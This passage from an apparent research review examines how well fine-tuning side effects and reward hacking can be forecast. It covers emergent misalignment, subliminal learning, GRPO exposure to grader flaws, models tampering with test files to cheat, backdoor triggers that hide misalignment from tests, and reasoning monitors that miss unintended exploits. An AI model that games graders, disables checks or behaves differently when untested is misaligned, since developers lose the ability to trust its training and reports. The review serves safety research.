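| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | About 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data meant to teach no trait | 0.34 |
| Known correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
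| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

A *system prompt* is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. It requires no training, so 0.58 is a good result for very little compute, though Hunter and colleagues could test it on only two of the three models. Putting eight example answers in the prompt worked well (0.67) for a base model, which has only been pretrained, but badly (0.16) for the version of the same model that its developer had trained to follow instructions.

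The third row is more awkward for theories of how traits are connected, because its prediction doesn't depend on which trait the researchers were training. It relies only on a given model's tendency to move in the same direction whatever it is taught, so a forecaster could get a respectable correlation without understanding the new data. Qwen3.5-9B moved back towards its base model, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less care for the user. Fine-tuning seems to have undone part of the developer's earlier work. Estimating the average change takes many earlier runs on the same model, and the easier substitute, fine-tuning on neutral data, did much less well.

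Claude Opus 5.5 could read the definitions of the traits, the test questions and the scoring instructions, but it saw no results. In separate attempts, it was told to reason from a particular theory. One theory was that training picks out the simplest feature that fits the data. Others concerned personas, the geometry of the model's internal representations, or human psychology. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory clearly did better than letting Claude use its own judgement. Claude made one set of forecasts for all three models, so it could not have captured differences between them.

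The models forecast their own changes even less accurately than Claude did, predicting the right direction 60% of the time compared with Claude's 64%. Neither this result nor the AUROC of 0.448 in Chen and colleagues' test supports the idea that a model has useful private knowledge of how training will change it.

### Using the model's internal activity

A forecaster can also examine how the starting model represents a trait. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models towards one value at a time, then tested each model in scenarios where it had to choose between two actions, each supported by a different value.

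Let a be how often the base model acts in line with some second value, and a′ how often it does so after training on the first. The effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because training closed half the remaining gap. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5.

To predict G, Liu and colleagues had the base model write answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. They subtracted the model's average internal activity on the opposing answers from its average on the supporting ones, which gives a direction for that value. Their forecast for a pair of values is how closely the two directions align, and it had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. When they instead compared written descriptions of the values, using a standard measure of sentence similarity, the correlation was 0.05. Similarity between two values'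 descriptions was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the values would move together in training.

Liu and colleagues give a ceiling of 0.89 for this kind of forecast. The ceiling exists because similarity is the same in both directions, but the effect of training on honesty on a model's humility need not equal the effect of training on humility on its honesty. They found the ceiling by averaging the two effects in each pair and correlating the averages with the original effects. This correlation is easily high because each average contains the effect it is supposed to predict. It would be about 0.71 even if the two effects in each pair were unrelated, and 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.6 between them. A forecast that accounted for direction could do better than 0.89. Still, the gap between 0.45 and 0.89 shows that most of the predictable pattern is missing.

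Liu and colleagues' method needs no training data, only the name of a value and some examples of it. It therefore can't detect anything peculiar to a dataset. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, start from the dataset instead. They run the untrained examples through the starting model, record its internal activity at the last token of each, and take the average, h. They then ask the model test questions while adding this average to its activity at every layer:

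new activity = a + c·h,

where a is the model's usual activity and c sets the strength. If the answers shift, they predict that fine-tuning on the data would shift them the same way.

For the main test, people and language models screened the fine-tuning data to remove anything related to a target, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan. Fine-tuning on such data can still change how often a model names the target as its favourite, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. The results for Qwen3-14B were as follows.

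| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third gets the direction right but predicts a rise of about 13 percentage points, when the actual rise was 89. The fourth gets the direction wrong. On a second model, Qwen2.5-32B, the method predicted 23.2% for pandas when the true figure was 63.4%. Someone using the method to decide whether a dataset was safe would have badly underestimated the largest changes, which matter most.

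Choosing the strength c is also a problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a forecaster who has not yet trained the model can't tell which result is best, and too high a value makes the model produce nonsense. Even the close forecasts may therefore overstate the method's accuracy. Still, the method takes only about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, and it found some signal where GPT-4o, reading the same data, found none.

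The method also closely predicted the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code, which raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 45.4%, compared with a predicted 44.85%. But fine-tuning on secure code, the control, raised the rate even more, to 47.85%, so the security flaws did not make the model less safe in this experiment.

Internal activity may also help predict which questions a misaligned model will answer badly. Zhang and colleagues used the starting model's activity on each test question to predict the fine-tuned model's score on that question. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores. However, they had to fit the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it can't be used in this form before fine-tuning.

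### Preference data

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with training on preferences. Each item of data contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. A common method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In theory, the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, r is the reward implied by the preferences, and β limits how far the model may move. If two answers start out equally likely and the reward for one is higher by β, it ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Any feature that tends to go with the preferred answers should therefore become more common, whether or not the developer wanted it to.

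That suggests a direct forecast. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, a public preference dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and grouped features that tend to occur together. They measured how much more often each group appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They then trained the model and measured how much more often each group appeared in the model's own answers.

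The first measurement explained 90% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.9). For behaviour tied to a particular kind of prompt, it explained 58%. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only around 0.1% of the data.

One especially useful forecast was that training on Dolci would make the model refuse fewer unsafe requests, because its preferred answers complied with such requests more often than developers of a safe model would want. Standard safety tests confirmed the forecast. The search also found stranger behaviors that the data would teach, such as flattering people who had speculative ideas about physics and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. The trained model did more of both, and almost all the links were invented.

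The R² of 0.9 is far higher than any other result here, but the task was easier. Bhalla and colleagues measured the change on prompts from the same dataset and with the same features that they had used for the forecast. Their main result shows that the model learned what the preferences rewarded. Emergent misalignment is a change in situations unlike the training data, and only their safety tests come close to measuring that. Preference data also include rejected answers, which show what the model should move away from. Ordinary fine-tuning data lack this information.

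### Why pilot runs beat judgement

In both large comparisons, forecasts based on earlier training runs beat forecasts based on reading and reasoning. Hunter and colleagues got by far their best predictions from fine-tuning other models on the same data. When Chen and colleagues showed three frontier models how weaker models had changed after the same fine-tuning, the frontier models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the list.

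The four-number forecaster did better still without seeing any run on the new dataset, but it relied on past experiments as well as judgement. Language models rated the data, and the forecaster learned its base rates and how much weight to give those ratings from 154 earlier fine-tuning runs.

A pilot run has an advantage over a reader because it responds to everything in the data. Someone reading financial advice is unlikely to think that the length of the safe answers will matter. Hunter and colleagues found another hidden influence in an earlier version of their experiment, in which they fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers that three other models had written without being told to display a trait. The Llama model generally moved towards the character of whichever model had written its data. The correlation was 0.90 in one case, but in another it was 0.38, which was no better than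 chance. A pilot run on the same data would include this influence automatically.

Readers also have to work from what words mean, while a model generalises according to its own representations. This is the most likely explanation for why descriptions of values predicted almost nothing in Liu and colleagues' study. Their value directions were also very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between the patterns. If models organise values similarly, it makes sense that one model's side effects would help predict another's.

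The agreement is in rank correlation, which ignores the overall size of the changes. Domingues and colleagues' results suggest that the size can differ enormously between models, so a pilot on one model might correctly show that deception will rise more than toxicity but be far off about how much either will rise. Also, Hunter and colleagues' three models came from only two families, and two were versions of the same model.

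The pilot also has to resemble the real run. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning towards a trait predicted the side effects of supervised fine-tuning with a correlation of only 0.42, even though both used the same model and aimed at the same trait. Nobody knows how close 0.71 is to the best possible score, because the researchers ran each fine-tuning only once. Repeating the runs with a second seed would have shown how well one run predicts another with the same setup. Because fine-tuning results can vary a lot with the seed, the best possible score could be well below 1.

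Forecasting is often unnecessary for a small dataset, because fine-tuning on 1,000 examples takes little compute and one can test the result directly. Forecasts become worthwhile when the full run needs a lot of compute, when there are many candidate datasets to screen, or when creating the misaligned model would itself be a risk.

### What the tests leave out

All of these scores measure a proxy for the behaviour that developers care about. Chen and colleagues' questions offer four prepared answers, and a model that picks the flattering one might never write it unprompted. They also counted some very small changes. In 15% of the cases where a fault appeared after training on data that was not purely harmless, the fault's rate rose by less than one percentage point.

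They checked the connection with open-ended behaviour by using their forecasts to clean a dataset. They deleted the examples that seemed responsible for the predicted faults, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest, and had another model hold 1,500 long conversations with it. The cleaned data caused slightly less misalignment than the full dataset on the multiple-choice questions, but in the conversations the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Deleting the same number of examples at random gave a better multiple-choice result for this model, so even the small improvement may have had little to do with the forecasts.

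A single misalignment rate can also fail to show which behaviours changed. Much of the research on emergent misalignment uses eight questions from the original study. Domingues and colleagues compared these with their own longer tests and found that the eight questions were a good guide to the total amount of misalignment but a poor guide to its kind. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Their models fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset that started the field, averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, but discrimination rose by an average of 0.18 on the longer tests. A forecast of "no emergent misalignment" would therefore have seemed correct if checked only against the eight questions.

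A forecast about average behaviour can be correct and still miss harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, and it was misaligned only when that trigger was present. If the test questions didn't include the trigger, the model would appear unchanged, and a forecast of no change would be scored as correct.

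## Predicting which reward flaw a model will exploit, and when

A supervised fine-tuning example affects a model even if the model would never have written it, but reinforcement learning can strengthen an exploit only if the model tries it and the grader accepts it. Predicting reward hacking therefore requires knowing about both the model and the grader.

### An exploit has to be tried and rewarded

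Most experiments on this question use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes in a review of grader errors that GRPO amplifies whatever answers the grader accepts, whether or not they are correct. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

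*Propensity* is how often a model produces a given kind of answer when sampled. The *false-positive rate* is how often the grader accepts a given kind of wrong answer as correct. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two to get an exploit's *exposure*. They then multiply exposure by the number of answers per training step to get the expected number of times the exploit is rewarded in each step.

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. It uses exploit A in 4% of them, and the grader accepts A 25% of the time, which gives 256 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 2.56 rewarded tries per step. It uses exploit B in only 0.5% of answers, but the grader accepts B 90% of the time, which gives about 1.15 rewarded tries per step. A's higher exposure predicts that the model will exploit it first, even though an audit of the grader alone would rank B as more dangerous.

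A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model will learn to exploit its errors. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified grader that accepts all correct answers at one rate and all wrong answers at another. Wrong answers disappear during training if the rate for correct answers is higher, and take over if it is lower. This rule would class a grader that accepts 97% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones as safe, although a real grader with those averages may accept one kind of wrong answer far more often than the rest. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested graders with deliberate, systematic errors on a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, the model learned slowly, stopped improving or collapsed, and the grader's overall error rate was little help in predicting which.

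### Planting exploits at known rates

Lyu and colleagues tested exposure on flaws that real graders already had. The graders were language models that compared an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. They sometimes accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a stray symbol, a bare claim to be correct or an instruction to the grader. The researchers used 14 families of these answers and measured how often each grader accepted a typical member of each family across 471 problems.

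The trained model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the families. Even if a grader had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03 rewarded tries per step.

The researchers therefore raised the propensities by including examples of each exploit family in the fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting models so that every family received each share once. Since the shares did not depend on how often graders accepted each family, the design could separate the effect of propensity from that of the false-positive rate.

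The researchers tested the model every ten steps and recorded the share of its answers that used an exploit and were wrong but still passed the grader. They defined onset as the first test at which this share was at least five percentage points above its starting value, if the next test confirmed the rise. The 36 main runs covered seven graders, and 12 of those runs led to exploitation.

### Which exploit came first

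In all 12 runs, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither.

Exposure's advantage looks smaller in a different test. Across all the exploits in the 24 runs with the four main graders, exposure separated those that took hold from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. A developer who had audited only the grader could therefore have ruled out most of the harmless exploits. Knowing the propensities helped mainly in distinguishing among the dangerous ones.

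A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted whether the model would exploit it with an AUROC of 0.379, worse than guessing. One grader, a fine-tuned version of another, was more accurate than the original (0.979 compared with 0.933). On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned grader accepted two of the exploit families on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

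The 12 successes are not fully independent, because the runs began from only three models. The evidence that propensity itself causes exploitation is also only suggestive. In the runs with the main graders, exploits took hold in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, two of 112 at the middle dose and seven of 112 at the highest. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. If an exploit takes hold after a roughly fixed number of rewarded tries, doubling its exposure should halve the time to onset. The fitted relationship was close to that:

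onset step ≈ 281 / x^1.03,

where x is the expected number of rewarded tries per step. For exploit A, with x = 2.56, the formula gives about step 107, with a 90% window from about step 57 to step 200. Exploit B would probably not have taken hold at all within the 300 steps of a run, because no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 did so in the main runs. That threshold also correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with graders that the researchers had held back for testing.

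### Predictions recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues used two designs for the ten runs with recorded predictions. In four runs, they repeated an earlier experiment but added a rule that rejected one of the exploits, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. Predictions of the first exploit based on exposure were correct in three of the four runs, while those based on the false-positive rate alone were correct in none. When the rule blocked the exploit that had prevailed in the earlier experiment, the model learned a different one, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later.

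The failed prediction points to a weakness in exposure. The grader accepted the predicted exploit 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the model's answers. Using the exploit was hardly better than answering normally, and it never spread.

In the other six runs, the researchers planted only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one exploit and either the false-positive rate or propensity predicted the other. Exposure predicted the correct exploit in all six runs, and every onset fell within the predicted window.

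Random guessing between two candidates would get all six right only one time in 64. But in every run the predicted flaw had more than twice the exposure of the other, and the researchers did not train starting models whose predicted order was uncertain. The result is therefore little evidence that the predictions would hold when two flaws have similar exposure. The predicted windows for onset were also wide (steps 44 to 153 in one case), and all six onsets came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. A developer who planned to stop training shortly before the predicted onset would have stopped too late.

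### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Half of the runs with the main graders used hard problems, and half used easy ones. The original model solved about 17% of the hard problems and about 76% of the easy ones. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, even though some exploits had an exposure as high as 9.4 on easy ones.

GRPO's comparison within groups can explain this. In a group of eight answers, let q be the share that the grader accepts. The advantage of an accepted answer is then

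√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

If the grader accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer has an advantage of 2.47, and if it accepts seven, each has an advantage of 0.35. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of roughly 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one. An accepted exploit therefore influenced the model about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

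This formula leaves out the tries that the grader rejects, which have a negative advantage. If the grader accepts an exploit with probability F, the average advantage per try is proportional to

(F − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

Training favours an exploit only if the grader accepts it more often than the group's average answer. If the grader accepts the exploit at rate p and the group's answers at average rate q, the exploit's normalized advantage is (p − q)/√(q(1 − q)). If p is 0.25 for exploit A and 0.9 for exploit B, then on hard problems with q = 0.2, the advantage is 0.125 for A and 1.75 for B. On easy problems with q = 0.64, it is 0.54 for B but −0.81 for A, so training would make A rarer.

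Multiplying the average advantage by propensity gives an alternative to exposure. In the invented case on hard problems, the alternative score is 0.005 for A and about 0.009 for B, so it predicts B where exposure predicts A. Lyu and colleagues calculated both scores for their own runs, and each correctly predicted the first exploit in all 12 main runs, all six runs with two planted exploits and three of the four with a blocked exploit. The alternative had a higher AUROC (0.993 versus 0.974), mostly because it gave low scores to exploits on easy problems. The experiments give little basis for choosing between the two scores when they disagree about the first exploit.

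The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the result. The researchers cite earlier evidence from CATCH, a coding testbed with deliberate loopholes, that both a model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward affect when hacking begins.

However, easy tasks do not always protect against reward hacking. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a small Llama model wrote short texts that had to follow formatting rules, and part of its reward secretly depended on using the word "silver". When the rules were almost impossible to satisfy, the word appeared in half of the texts by step 38. This took 47 steps when the only rule was trivially easy, and 77 when the rules were moderately difficult.

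The two results are compatible if the important difference is whether an exploit replaces good work or can accompany it. A fake answer to a mathematics problem replaces a real one and can receive no more reward than a correct answer, so it gains little when most answers are correct. A secret bonus for a word is added to the reward for the task. Once every text follows the rules, the bonus is the only remaining difference in reward within a group. A forecaster therefore needs to know which kind of exploit is available.

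### Later takeovers

A model may not keep using the first exploit it learns. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives equations for how GRPO and two related methods shift a model between strategies. Once a strategy has an advantage, training makes it more common and suppresses the others, which strengthens its lead.

The spread of an exploit also changes the average acceptance rate. Suppose exploit A, which the grader accepts 25% of the time, now makes up most of the model's answers. The average acceptance rate in each group is then close to 25%, so A no longer has much advantage. If the model still produces exploit B at all, and the grader accepts B 90% of the time, B will spread quickly.

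Lyu and colleagues observed a second exploit taking hold in six runs, and each time the grader accepted it more often than the first. In four runs, exposure and the false-positive rate had predicted different planted exploits. In three of those, the exploit with the higher false-positive rate took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploit and had replaced it by the end of the run. These three later exploits had exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46 before training. In the fourth run, the exploit with the higher false-positive rate disappeared from the model's answers before it could benefit from that rate.

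The false-positive rate may therefore predict a model's behavior late in a long run better than exposure does, as long as the exploit survives until then. We can't predict from the starting model whether it will survive, because that depends on how strongly the first exploit crowds out the others.

### Exploits that nobody planted

The judge study trained only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and looked only for known exploits. In the main runs, planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the three control runs without them, no exploit became established. Exposure can rank exploits that a model already produces, but this experiment does not show how a model would start producing them on its own.

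Contaminated training data may lead a model to exploit a reward flaw. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle that they could either solve or cheat on by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. When trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two of eight models learned to tamper. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, all of which had passed the check, about 1.2% of them by cheating. After this fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning, two models that had not cheated before did so on more than 96% of problems.

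In a controlled comparison with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, cheating began earlier when cheats made up 10% or 20% of the data than when they made up 5%. We would expect this from greater exposure, since the check always rewarded successful tampering. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did not cheat even after training on the contaminated answers. All the models had cheating rates near zero at the start of reinforcement learning, so a rough measurement of that rate would not have shown which ones would later cheat.

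The contaminated data may also have influenced which exploit a model learned. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen the cheats learned to disable the check, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had not seen them learned to change the puzzle's target. The models also differed in size, so this comparison can't show whether the data caused the difference.

Any forecast that relies on sampling can miss rare exploits. For example, a sample of 4,000 answers can easily miss an exploit that appears less than once in 1,300. Prime Intellect tested how much this matters by asking a model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarding a single word.

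| Secretly rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

Even "Tuesday" had reached 48% of stories by step 100. Because the grader rewarded the word every time, exposure differed only because starting frequencies did, and it would have ranked the words correctly. But the timing formula from the judge study would have been badly wrong, because "forgotten" started 25 times as common as "copper" and took hold only about four times as fast. If a word's share grows by a constant factor at each step, the time to reach half depends on the logarithm of its starting share, which would produce a weak relationship like this one.

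High exposure does not guarantee growth, either. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied ordinary errors in the tests used to grade programming tasks. Each task had about three tests, and some wrong programs passed them all. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This count depends on both how often the model makes a mistake and how often the tests miss it, so it measures each task's exposure almost directly.

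The count predicted where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. Yet over 400 steps, the share of such programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. One likely reason is that the wrong programs had no shared trick that training could reinforce across tasks. In the largest category that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different.

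Failure to transfer may also explain why EleutherAI, in *Investigating reward hacking*, had more difficulty than expected in getting models to learn exploits through reinforcement learning. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of known exploit, and suspected that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another. Exposure does not account for this kind of transfer.

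### Simulating a training run

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict when a known exploit will become dominant. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. The forecast covers the whole training *recipe*, meaning the starting model, the order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and settings such as the learning rate.

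For each training prompt, the simulator stores only the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack, or do something else, and it does not represent the model's parameters. At each step, it samples answers from these probabilities, calculates their rewards relative to the group, and updates the probabilities.

The updates act on log-odds. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of hacking relative to "something else". In simplified form, the rule is

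new Δ = (1 + ηa)Δ + ηb,

where η is the learning rate. The number a strengthens or weakens changes that have already occurred, and b introduces new ones. Suppose the model starts out answering a prompt correctly 20% of the time, hacking 1% of the time and doing something else 79% of the time. If Δ for hacking reaches 3 and nothing else changes, the share of hacks rises to about 17%.

Both a and b depend on the answers sampled for other prompts, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Because the simulator learns these connections from completed training runs, it can represent this transfer, which exposure leaves out.

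The researchers collected 325 runs on coding problems, but for the main forecast they fitted the simulator to only ten, all of a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model, which they had trained ten times with each recipe. As a comparison, they used five of each recipe's ten runs to predict the other five.

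| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

A simulation can predict onset more accurately than real training runs because onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe. The median of five real runs is a noisy estimate, while the simulator can produce 100 runs with little compute. The comparison covers only eight recipes. For one of them, both methods had zero error, probably because the researchers record the final training step as the onset when hacking never becomes dominant. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

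Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose a *curriculum*, the order in which the model sees the prompts. They designed several by hand, picked the four that looked most promising in simulation, and trained the model on each. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four baseline orders. The models also wrote correct programs slightly more often before onset.

The baselines make this delay look larger than a developer should expect. They included one order that put the most hackable problems first and another that put the easiest first, and the easy-first order led to hacking sooner than many of the alternatives. The delay is also a difference between the averages of two groups of four curricula, so it does not show how much a single chosen curriculum would improve on a random order. Across all eight curricula, the rank correlation between the simulated and actual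 onset of hacking was 0.79.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator begins to save compute by the third recipe a developer wants to compare. This excludes the compute used to measure the starting model. The researchers sampled that model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems, which produced about a million answers, roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model uses. They could reuse those measurements for every recipe with the same starting model.

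The simulator can't forecast a run on new prompts because it learns separate numbers for each prompt. It also treats all hacking as one category, so it predicts when hacking will take over but not which exploit the model will use.

### Why the starting rate does not fix the onset

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate sometimes took longer to reach onset, and that the same starting model reached onset at very different times under different training recipes. These results seem to conflict with the judge study, in which the exploit with the highest exposure always came first in the main runs.

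Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run. These exploits share the same learning rate, prompts and number of answers, so these factors have little effect on the order in which the exploits emerge. Deng and colleagues compared different runs, where the same factors can speed up or delay every exploit. Exposure does include the number of answers, since doubling the answers per step doubles the expected number of rewarded tries. Consistent with this, hacking began earlier in the simulator study when the model wrote more answers per prompt.

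A starting rate is also less informative than exposure because it measures only propensity, which predicted poorly on its own in the judge study. The hacking rate in the simulator study also includes some attempts that did not earn the reward.

The influence of a hack on training also depends on which problems the model hacks. On a problem the model almost never solves, a successful hack may be the only accepted answer in a group of eight, which gives it an advantage of 2.47. If the model usually solves the problem, the hack may be one of seven accepted answers, each with an advantage of 0.35. Two models could therefore both start out hacking in 2% of their answers, but each successful hack would have seven times as much influence on the model that hacks problems it almost never solves.

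Prompt order could change when hacking starts, for the same reason. Deng and colleagues suggest that an easy-first curriculum concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are rarer and compete less with hacks.

Even in ordinary learning, models with the same starting score can improve at different speeds. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a large model that began reinforcement learning with equal scores for conversation. The version fine-tuned on more concise reasoning improved much faster under the same training recipe.

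Exposure is therefore better for ranking the flaws within a planned run, while a simulator or pilot run is better for comparing recipes. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same training runs, so they have not been compared directly.

### Warning signs during training

Other methods examine *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, so they give early warnings rather than forecasts made before training.

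In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against incomplete tests with three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the task. They asked the model whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and what might explain a mismatch. Two other language models rated the replies. The warning score was the share of programs for which all three replies received at least 4 out of 5.

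This score passed 0.35 around step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive checkpoints, began around step 164. The 40-step lead depends on a threshold the researchers chose to describe the curves, though they report the same order of events for nearby values.

Better evidence comes from comparing checkpoints with similar current hacking rates, which shows that the warning score contained information missing from the current rate. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the average hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if the score was low and 37% if it was high. Low-scoring checkpoints that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of answers reached only 25%.

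Whether a model with a high score hacks also depends on the reward. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a complete set of tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3% of answers while the score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps. The score appears to measure an ability that the model uses when the reward favors hacking. It can't be computed for an exploit that nobody has identified, because it requires examples of the loophole.

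EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate how often a model will use an exploit while the exploit is still too rare to find by ordinary sampling. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, then had the original model continue from the first few words of the copy's reasoning, which made exploits more common. To correct for this, they weighted each exploit by the probability that the original model would write those first words, divided by the probability that the copy would. If the original would write an opening once in a million times and the copy once in a hundred, an exploit that followed would count as 1/10,000 of an exploit.

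The estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the true rate was about 3 in 10,000 and the estimate was about 100,000 times smaller. However, the trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints predicted which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed a rate of 10%, with an AUROC of 1.00.

That perfect score came from an easy test. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a model the researchers had never trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from one that was not. They also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, which made the exploits develop more predictably.

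The method failed to estimate early rates partly because it relied on the model reasoning about an exploit before using it. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of successful exploits followed reasoning that contained no exploit-related words, compared with 16.7% at a later checkpoint. The early exploits looked accidental, and a monitor that searched the model's reasoning for signs of intent would have missed most of them.

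## Whether forecasts can guide reward design for frontier models

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Deng and colleagues made forecasts for runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. Frontier models, the most capable ones, are far larger, and their training combines many kinds of task and reward. Their developers would want a forecast before the run, while they can still fix the reward.

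The published methods suggest that a developer could list the possible exploits, measure how exposed each one is, repair the riskiest, recompute the ranking, and use pilot runs to choose between training orders. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately, mostly on small models, but nobody appears to have tested all of it in one run.

### Listing and measuring the exploits

The list comes first because a forecast can rank only the exploits on it. Developers can draw on earlier runs, published attacks on graders, and searches of their own training environments. (An *environment* is a set of tasks together with the tools the model may use and the program that assigns the reward.)

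This is the only step with evidence from frontier models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of all environments before and during training runs. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so a smaller share probably had an exploitable reward.

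A flag means that a model could exploit an environment or that the environment has some other flaw. It isn't a forecast that a particular model will learn a particular exploit. Anthropic doesn't report how many flagged environments would have led to hacking, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate. It did find that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, leaving flawed environments in training.

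Next, the developer measures how often the starting model tries each exploit and how often the grader accepts it, which together give the exposure. The evidence for this step comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with graders of up to 35 billion parameters. Lyu and colleagues found that small details of the measurement matter. Two answers of the same type, such as two ways of claiming to be correct, can have very different acceptance rates, and some answers differed from their type's average by as much as 67 percentage points. An audit should therefore test the exact answers the model tends to produce, using the same grader prompt and settings as the training run.

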